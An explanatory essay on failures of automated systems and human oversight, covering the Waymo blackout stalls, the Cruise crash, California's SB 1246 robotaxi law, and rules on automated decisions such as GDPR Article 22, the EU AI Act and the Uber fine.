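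Rare faults can go unnoticed in the first stage of a staged rollout. A fault that crashes one machine in 10,000 would hit only eight of the first 80,000, and support staff might take these for ordinary crashes. The first stage also doesn't help if the new code never runs during it. Knight installed its code on a few servers at a time, but customers did not send the orders that set off the fault until 1 August. CrowdStrike's earlier files had also reached real machines, but they did not use the twenty-first value.

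When a fault appears, engineers usually go back to the previous version, which they call rollback. At Knight this multiplied the damage, because the old code was no longer safe with the new orders. At CrowdStrike the old version was safe, but the crashed machines could not receive it. A company that relies on rollback has to keep the old version working, rehearse the return to it, and give each machine a way to recover without the part that failed. For example, a machine that crashed three times in a row could start without the newest file. It would then run with weaker protection, which an attacker might try to bring about.

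### Cars that stop and wait for advice

A system that cannot safely continue needs a default state. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure what to do.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes first asked a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go. These employees advise the car but do not steer it. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, they wait for a car to contact them rather than monitoring the cars.

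Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But in a filing with California's public utilities commission, the company counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the other cars.

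The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes a March 2026 city hearing on the blackout. It reports at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure appears to count each stop as a separate car, and one car could have stopped several times.

Despite the high recovery rate, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Some cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult when remote assistance treats each car separately.

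At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, said he had phoned the company's chief executive to ask her to get the cars off the road. He told reporters that Waymo complied but had responded only after the city informed it of the problems, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Koopman called the event an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Like Knight, Waymo could stop the whole system but found it harder to decide when to do so.

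Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, but some specialists in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suggest that the blackout had disrupted the mobile network that connects the cars to remote staff. The difference matters because extra staff would shorten a queue but could not answer a car that had no signal. Outsiders have had trouble checking Waymo's explanation because in January the company declined to give regulators the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). It later released the count of stops, but at the March hearing it still would not say how long cars had blocked traffic or how many remote staff it had for each car.

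Afterwards Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also introduced a system for handling the most important problems first and gave staff on its emergency hotline more training. The main change to the cars makes them less dependent on human confirmation, because waiting for it had become a hazard. Whether this makes them safer overall depends on how often remote staff used to catch a mistake. Senator Edward Markey investigated seven driverless-vehicle companies in early 2026 and complained in a letter to the federal road-safety regulator that they had refused to disclose even how often remote staff intervene.

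### When the safe manoeuvre is the dangerous one

A car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, so designers may program driverless cars to pull over after a collision. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked but also hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi began to pull over, dragging the woman about 6 metres underneath it.

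California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one. A human driver who had just seen a woman fall in front of the car would have had a strong reason not to move it.

Waymo's cars caused trouble by standing still, while Cruise's car did so by moving, so no single default is safe in both situations. The right default depends on facts that the car may have misread. If a remote employee had to look through the cameras before a car moved after a collision, the check would take only moments in an isolated crash. But after an earthquake, it could leave hundreds of cars waiting in the road, as the confirmations did in the blackout.

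### Paying for the worst hour

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. As with the delivery vehicles in the earlier staffing example, a ratio that is enough on an ordinary day can cause long waits when many cars need help at once. If 1,000 cars in one city each needed a minute's help at the same moment, and all 70 agents worked only on those cars, the last car would wait about 14 minutes.

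An early draft of a California bill, SB 1246, would have required one remote employee for every three cars. For its whole fleet, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty, about 14 times as many as it has, which would have removed much of the saving from not employing drivers. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected, fairly, that the ratio ignored how often cars request help.

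The version that the governor signed on 30 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), drops the ratio and takes effect in July 2028. Companies will need enough staff to respond immediately whenever a car or an official requests help, and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions identified in their own planning. A company that underestimates peak demand, as Waymo apparently did, could therefore plan for too few sessions. The duty to respond immediately also lapses if a wider failure outside the company's control cuts off a car's mobile connection, as some experts suspected had happened in December.

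The law will therefore also require companies to send a technician at once when a car is blocking traffic or an emergency official asks for one. Writing for an association of Californian cities that supported the bill, Conklin (2026) notes in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that companies previously had no duty to help at the scene.

A court may impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. If the law had applied to the three cars known to have hindered emergency crews in December, the maximum would have been $30,000, probably too little to pay for one extra employee. Each failure to send a technician can cost up to another $5,000, so Waymo could have owed up to $315,000 more if it had failed to send one to all 63 cars it had to retrieve. Penalties for repeated failures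 could make it worth paying for spare staff, but those for a single bad day might not.

Other rules let outsiders intervene without a mayor's phone call. Regulations announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) let local emergency officials declare an area off limits. The company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, and it must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. The state can also restrict the size of its fleet. An order to leave will not move a car that is stuck in a jam or waiting for advice, but it can keep other cars away.

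Remote staff can introduce errors as well as prevent them. All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from a remote employee, but his office replied that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. An agent hurrying through a long queue of requests is more likely to give such advice, so a company planning for its busiest hour has to allow agents enough time to examine each request properly.

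### How much one bad day can tell

The blackout does not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who also caused accidents and jams that day. Comparing them requires accident rates, which are hard to measure reliably because serious accidents are so rare. A research summary quoted in Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) puts the driving needed at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

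Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, and a driverless fleet covers 100 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the human drivers would have about a 37 per cent chance of the same record. Its chance of driving 300 million miles without a death would be about 5 per cent. After each major software update, miles driven with the old version may no longer count as evidence of the fleet's safety.

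Driving more miles will not establish how a fleet behaves when one failure affects many cars at once. A hundred million miles of mostly ordinary driving may include only one citywide blackout, which gives a sample of one. CrowdStrike's years of harmless files and Knight's years of normal trading have the same limitation. Incident reports partly make up for this because they reveal weaknesses that averages conceal, such as a limit that was not connected to the program it was supposed to restrain. But like the official inquiries, they leave out the days when the safeguards worked.

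From July 2028, California will collect companies' records of stoppages and technicians' response times every quarter and publish summaries for each company. These should show how well companies handle isolated breakdowns, but most quarters won't include a large blackout or an earthquake. A regulator could get better evidence of how companies would handle such events by ordering a drill in which several hundred parked cars send requests for help at once and inspectors time how long the last one waits.

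## What laws and regulators require, and whether oversight works

California's robotaxi law requires a company to respond immediately when a car sends a request for help, but laws on automated decisions about people rarely specify how quickly anyone must act. These laws differ mainly in when they require a person to be involved: before a decision takes effect, after somebody complains about it, or while the whole system is running. Two laws that both require human involvement could therefore protect the same person very differently.

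### Before the decision or after the complaint

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a housing allowance. There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Under the third, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. An agency that decides benefits by computer will usually need the third exception, so a claimant's protection would depend largely on national legislation.

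Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if an official plays a meaningful part in the decision, as the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). This gives agencies a reason to include an official in the process, even one who contributes little. Under European guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", but someone still has to judge whether the involvement is real.

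The question also arises when software only selects people for checks. In October 2024 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that Dutch agencies may do this without a specific law if they have investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination, and an official then meaningfully examines each case. In a letter the following August, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) added that selection must have no significant consequences before that examination. The Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, acknowledged in a reply that the regulator had found meaningful intervention missing, or at least not yet demonstrated, in some cases. Better records would solve the problem if officials did examine the files properly; otherwise, the tax authority would have to change how they work.

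The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 but has moved most human involvement to after the decision. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations leave most significant decisions to software alone, provided they tell people about the decisions, let them make representations and offer human intervention to those who ask. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records.

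Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring, credit and public benefits, to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

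These high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It probably would not cover a program that adds up the incomes of everyone at Anna Berg's address, or a scheme like Robodebt, although both could do as much harm as a system that learns from data. The GDPR does not distinguish between rule-based software and systems that learn from data.

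From January 2027, California's privacy regulations impose duties on businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, such as decisions about jobs and loans. People can opt out unless an exception applies, for example when the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The regulations do not cover decisions where a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with other relevant information and has authority to change the result. Colorado's SB 26-189 also imposes duties from January 2027.

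| Rule | When a person can step in | Who has to start it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, general rule | Before the decision takes effect | The organisation |
| GDPR Article 22, contract or consent | After the decision | The person affected |
| UK Act of 2025, most decisions | After the decision | The person affected |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is in use | Staff who oversee it |
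| California's regulations | Before, by opting out, or after, by appeal | The person affected |

The last column matters because many people never complain. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1,000 claimants. If 10 per cent of them ask for a review and reviewers correct 60 per cent of those cases, 60 people get their money. If officials check every refusal before it goes out and notice only one mistake in five, 200 people get their money. A fairly inattentive check of every refusal can therefore help more people than a careful review on request, though it costs far more because officials must also read all the correct refusals.

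### What makes an intervention meaningful

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) gives the fullest account of what an official needs. The regulator put a draft out for consultation in March and finalised it in July. The document presents questions for organisations to ask, which the regulator stresses are not a checklist. Most of the questions concern the official's information, authority, time and competence.

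The official should be able to consider facts that the software lacks and, where necessary, contact the person concerned. The draft describes an algorithm that treats a very large amount as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma, and another that marks a warehouse worker as underperforming because he clocked in late after seeing the dentist. If the official cannot weigh such facts, the decision may still count as solely automated. The field studies support this condition, since overrides worked best where staff had relevant information that the algorithm did not use.

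Authority to override a system must be usable in practice. Polish job-centre staff had the power to override the computer but seldom did, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes why they were afraid to. Staff read in a handbook that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors data protection in EU institutions, reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. We can therefore infer little from the low override rate about how good the groups were.

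Neither document sets a minimum time for a check, because the time needed depends on the decision. The EDPS points out that an operator needs less time to confirm that a picture shows somebody driving than to judge whether the driving broke the law. Social-media moderators often get a few seconds for each item an algorithm flags, and many of their decisions require this kind of judgement.

To be competent, an official should know roughly how the algorithm reaches its results and how often it is wrong. In the Dutch draft, another consideration is whether the official could make the decision without the algorithm. The draft recommends regularly giving staff cases to decide without it, which would also help preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected operators to lose. It suggests using a team where no one person could master both a medical speciality and the software.

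Drawing on research by Sterz and colleagues, the EDPS adds that overseers need "fitting intentions", meaning they want to reduce the risks to the people affected. An insurer can undermine this by telling staff not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also tended to put their employer's interests before fairness. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as automated whenever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. Its paper offers no legal interpretation, but this approach would remove much of the advantage of having someone press the accept button.

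### How to test an overseer

The simplest test of whether human oversight works is to count how often staff reject the computer's result. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But setting a target for how often staff reject results can do harm.

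The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, sensibly uses the rate at which staff change automated decisions only as a starting point for further investigation. A low rate can mean that the program makes few mistakes. Suppose a program makes 10,000 yes/no decisions and gets 98 per cent of them right. A perfect overseer would change 200. If a regulator treated any rate below 5 per cent as rubber-stamping, staff would have to change at least 500. Even if they corrected every mistake, they would also have to reverse 300 correct decisions, so errors would rise from 200 to 300.

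The regulator's other suggestion is to plant misleading data or false results among the ordinary work and see whether staff notice. This is more informative because the organisation knows the correct answers. If staff catch 20 of 50 planted errors, it can estimate that they catch 40 per cent of errors of that kind, give or take about 14 percentage points. It learns less about faults that nobody thought to plant. Staff who feel watched may also become reluctant to question the algorithm, so the regulator advises managers to explain such checks carefully.

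Staff can also come to trust an algorithm's list of suspects because everyone on it is supposed to be suspicious. The draft suggests adding some randomly chosen people to the list. An official who knows that some files were chosen at random has to read each one, and the organisation can compare what officials find in the two groups. The drawback is that officials look through the affairs of more innocent people.

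### A fine for leaving people out

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is the Dutch authority's €824,990,000 fine against Uber, which the European Data Protection Board confirms in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. According to regulators, no human was involved in these decisions. Blocked drivers could not earn through the app. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the decisions.

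The case began when more than 170 drivers complained to the French regulator, CNIL. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber disputes the finding and has appealed. Its spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company says that it never automated permanent deactivations and that it deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to the Greek outlet Newsbeast's *Πρόστιμο 825 εκατ. ευρώ στην Uber για αυτοματοποιημένες διακοπές συνεργασίας με οδηγούς*. That figure covers one year and leaves out drivers suspended for suspected fraud, so it does not show whether the fine is disproportionate.

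A fine of this size gives other companies a strong reason to involve people, but it came too late to help the drivers while they were blocked. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, the drivers complained in 2020, and the decision is dated August 2026. The EDPB reports that Uber has stopped the practices. The case gives companies little guidance on the harder question of whether a ten-second human check of each suspension is enough.

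### Laws written for software to apply

Other laws reduce the need for judgement. Since 2018, Danish ministries have had to consider whether new legislation is "digital-ready", which includes using objective criteria where possible so that software can process cases. The aims are simpler rules, faster answers and equal treatment. The policy allows professional judgement where a subject needs it, but a ministry that wants to leave a term open to interpretation has to justify the cost of deciding cases by hand.

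Such drafting can limit what an override can achieve, because the GDPR can bring a person into a decision but cannot give them discretion that another statute has removed. If the housing-allowance law defined a household as everyone registered at an address, the refusal of Anna Berg's claim would be legally correct. An official with plenty of time, full authority and all the facts about the brother's flat would still have to uphold it. Dutch drivers who appealed over a missing road sign faced the same obstacle.

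Defining "household" in the statute lets Parliament debate who counts as part of one and lets the public read the definition. If the term is left open, a programmer may interpret it unseen. The law would still need a hardship clause for cases that nobody thought of.

Australia has taken a different route to automation. A 2026 bill on its disability-insurance scheme would let computers make evaluative determinations, which involve weighing circumstances rather than checking a fact such as age. Software would then apply the existing open legal test. By contrast, the aged-care bill described earlier would let assessors depart from an algorithm. The Australian government has been planning a general framework for automated decisions since the Robodebt inquiry, but until it has one, each programme can divide decisions between people and software differently.

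### When a screen works like a rule

An agency can narrow its officials' discretion without changing any law. In the United States, examiners who make the first decision on a disability claim must use the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT). *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) explains that the tool takes examiners through a five-step test set out in regulations and controls which questions and options appear at each step. It then produces a standard explanation of the decision, which judges rely on if the claimant appeals.

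Suppose the regulations allow an examiner to reach a decision by either of two lines of reasoning, but the program offers only one. The program records the examiner's use of that one, and the judge sees a complete and orderly explanation. Nothing in the file shows that the other line was unavailable, so neither the judge nor the claimant has a reason to ask about it.

As evidence that this happens, Talbert cites a change to eCAT that stopped examiners from basing a decision on a particular medical-vocational rule. The agency changed the software but not the regulation. However, Talbert says the change prevented examiners from using the rule "inadvertently", which suggests that the agency may have been correcting a common mistake. If so, the change made decisions more lawful. His example from immigration enforcement is clearer. Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its risk-assessment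 software so that it could no longer recommend release, and one study estimated that this halved the number of releases.

US agencies must usually publish a draft of a binding rule and invite comments before adopting it. Talbert argues that a software change can have the same binding effect. He would apply this idea only to systems that officials must use for decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, that prevent officials from using lawful lines of reasoning in every case, and that produce the record the courts will read. Agencies would disclose how such a system restricts officials' choices and consult the public before major changes, but they would not have to publish the source code. An easier, partial remedy would be a box where examiners could record that the screen did not offer the reasoning they wanted to use. Courts could then examine these entries, and the agency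 would learn where the program was too narrow.

### Turning a duty into something an inspector can check

The AI Act's requirement that oversight of high-risk systems be "effective" is open-ended, but makers can use harmonised standards to learn in advance what satisfies it. European bodies such as CEN-CENELEC write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them officially. If a system meets one, regulators must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance in another way, but following the standard will usually be cheaper and safer.

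Such a standard might require a control for rejecting each result, a stop button that works within two seconds, a written description of the system's limits and a log of every override. An inspector could check all four in an afternoon, and inspectors in different countries would reach the same answer. This would give companies the advantages that Kaplow attributes to rules. The committee that set the standard would also have decided most of what effective oversight requires before any inspector saw the system in use.

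The Polish job-centre system could have passed a test like this. Staff could change the result, and the system recorded when they did. That log was one of the things that frightened them, though an inspector might count it as a safeguard. To call the oversight ineffective, a regulator would first have to overcome the presumption that it was adequate.

The presumption also covers only the requirements for the system itself, not the separate duty of the organisation using it to choose competent overseers and give them authority and support. A maker can deliver software with an excellent override function to an agency that gives its staff thirty seconds to review each case. Regulators therefore still have to examine how the organisation uses the system, which is the hardest thing to write precise criteria for. A standard could at least require the maker to measure how long a proper check takes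 and tell buyers, so that an agency could not plausibly claim thirty seconds was enough.

### Whether people can do what the laws ask

All these rules assume that a person in the right position will improve the decision. Green examined 41 policies from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress the official's discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" involvement without defining it precisely. He objects first that most research shows people cannot do what the policies expect of them.

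Green argues that the usual remedies do not help much. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more. In one experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians received advice on choosing antidepressants, and they chose less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation. Green also sees a contradiction in the policies. Governments adopt algorithms for consistency and then add people for flexibility, without saying how much of either they want. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, for example, let judges use a risk score in sentencing but defended the sentence under review on the ground that the score had made no difference.

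His second objection is that oversight makes bad systems acceptable. An agency can praise an algorithm's accuracy when it wants to buy one and point to the human check when critics find errors. If something goes wrong, the official closest to the decision takes the blame. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man based on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and disciplined the officers. The officers should have investigated further, but they had not chosen to buy the system. According to Green, the chief had himself admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

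In *Proceduralizing Control and Discretion* (2020), a paper on EU policy, the legal scholar Riikka Koulu argues that lawyers find human oversight attractive because it is a procedure, and procedures are easy to introduce and observe. A court can check that an official signed a decision much more easily than it can check that she thought about it. Koulu warns that oversight may become a formality that justifies automation without protecting anyone's rights. Her objection would hold even if people were excellent at spotting errors, because an agency could meet the requirement without using that ability.

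Green's first objection is broader than the current evidence supports. The call screeners in Allegheny County, whom he acknowledges as an exception, noticed many of the tool's miscalculated scores. One bail judge in ten improved on the algorithm, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, people who were better than the AI at a task did better still with its help. Much of the evidence against oversight also comes from people who lacked the conditions that regulators now recommend, so it shows that badly supported oversight fails. The Polish staff were afraid to intervene, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no facts that the model lacked.

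Supporting oversight well does not guarantee that it works. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens based its questions on legal guidelines, academic literature, court decisions and its own staff's experience. That is a reasonable way to write guidance, but it does not test the guidance. Most of the bail judges overrode badly even though they had authority and extra information. An agency could test whether these conditions help by giving randomly chosen officials more time or the power to phone claimants, planting errors in everyone's work, and comparing how many each group caught.

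Green would require an agency to justify in writing any algorithm it wants to adopt for important decisions, with evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would have to be able to review and approve the justification before the agency adopted the algorithm. Human checking would not make an algorithm acceptable if it was too unreliable to use alone. This requirement might have stopped Robodebt, whose lawfulness government lawyers had questioned before it began. But officials misled their own colleagues about that scheme, so somebody outside the agency would also need to verify the justification. Green's proposal applies before a system starts, so a person would still need to be able to notice and stop a fault that appears years later.

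### Too few staff, and officers who don't see the rules

Human oversight requirements need staff to carry them out, even when everyone supports them. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security official at the US Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that cuts to staff and contracts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". He was referring to AI tools that work on computer networks, not decisions on farmers' claims. An adviser at the US border agency spoke in favour of keeping humans involved at the same event, so Rojas's remark does not represent a common government position.

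The same arithmetic would apply to benefits, however. In a hypothetical agency, checking 100,000 decisions a year for 12 minutes each takes 20,000 hours, the working time of about 12 people. If cuts leave six people to check the same number of decisions, each check shrinks to six minutes. Time is the easiest of the regulators' four conditions to lose without anyone deciding to give it up, because the officials keep their authority, training and access to the files, and the written procedure stays the same.

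Rojas would instead restrict what the software can do, giving AI agents minimal privileges, monitoring them continuously, and letting them run without a person only where the agency had managed the risks well. The invented agency could similarly let its program grant claims but not refuse them. If a fifth of the decisions are refusals, six people would have about half an hour for each refusal. Nobody would check the grants, so more people would receive money they were not entitled to. That may be worth accepting if wrongful refusals do much more harm.

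Canada's immigration department uses software to sort applications for visitor visas. The software can find that a routine applicant is eligible, but only an officer can refuse an application. Green notes that Canadian government policy also requires a human to make the final decision where a system is likely to have large effects. But the department does not show officers the rules the software uses to sort applications.

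Those officers would do badly on the Dutch regulator's questions about competence, which include whether staff know how the algorithm reaches its result. But the same guidance warns that people hold on to the first thing they see, so a label such as "potential fraudster" affects how they read everything afterwards. An officer who doesn't know why an application was sent to her cannot defer to the reason, so she may be better able to judge an individual applicant on the evidence if she isn't told the rules.

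The protection is incomplete, because an officer who knows that the software has already removed the easy cases may assume that something is wrong with the rest. The department could counter this by mixing in some routine applications, as the Dutch draft suggests for risk selection. Officers' ignorance of the rules also does more harm as the number of cases grows. If the software wrongly sends applicants from one region for closer examination, each officer may treat her own applicants fairly without being able to see that they wait longer than others. To find and correct that fault, the department needs staff who know the rules, can compare results across all the groups, and have the authority to change the program.
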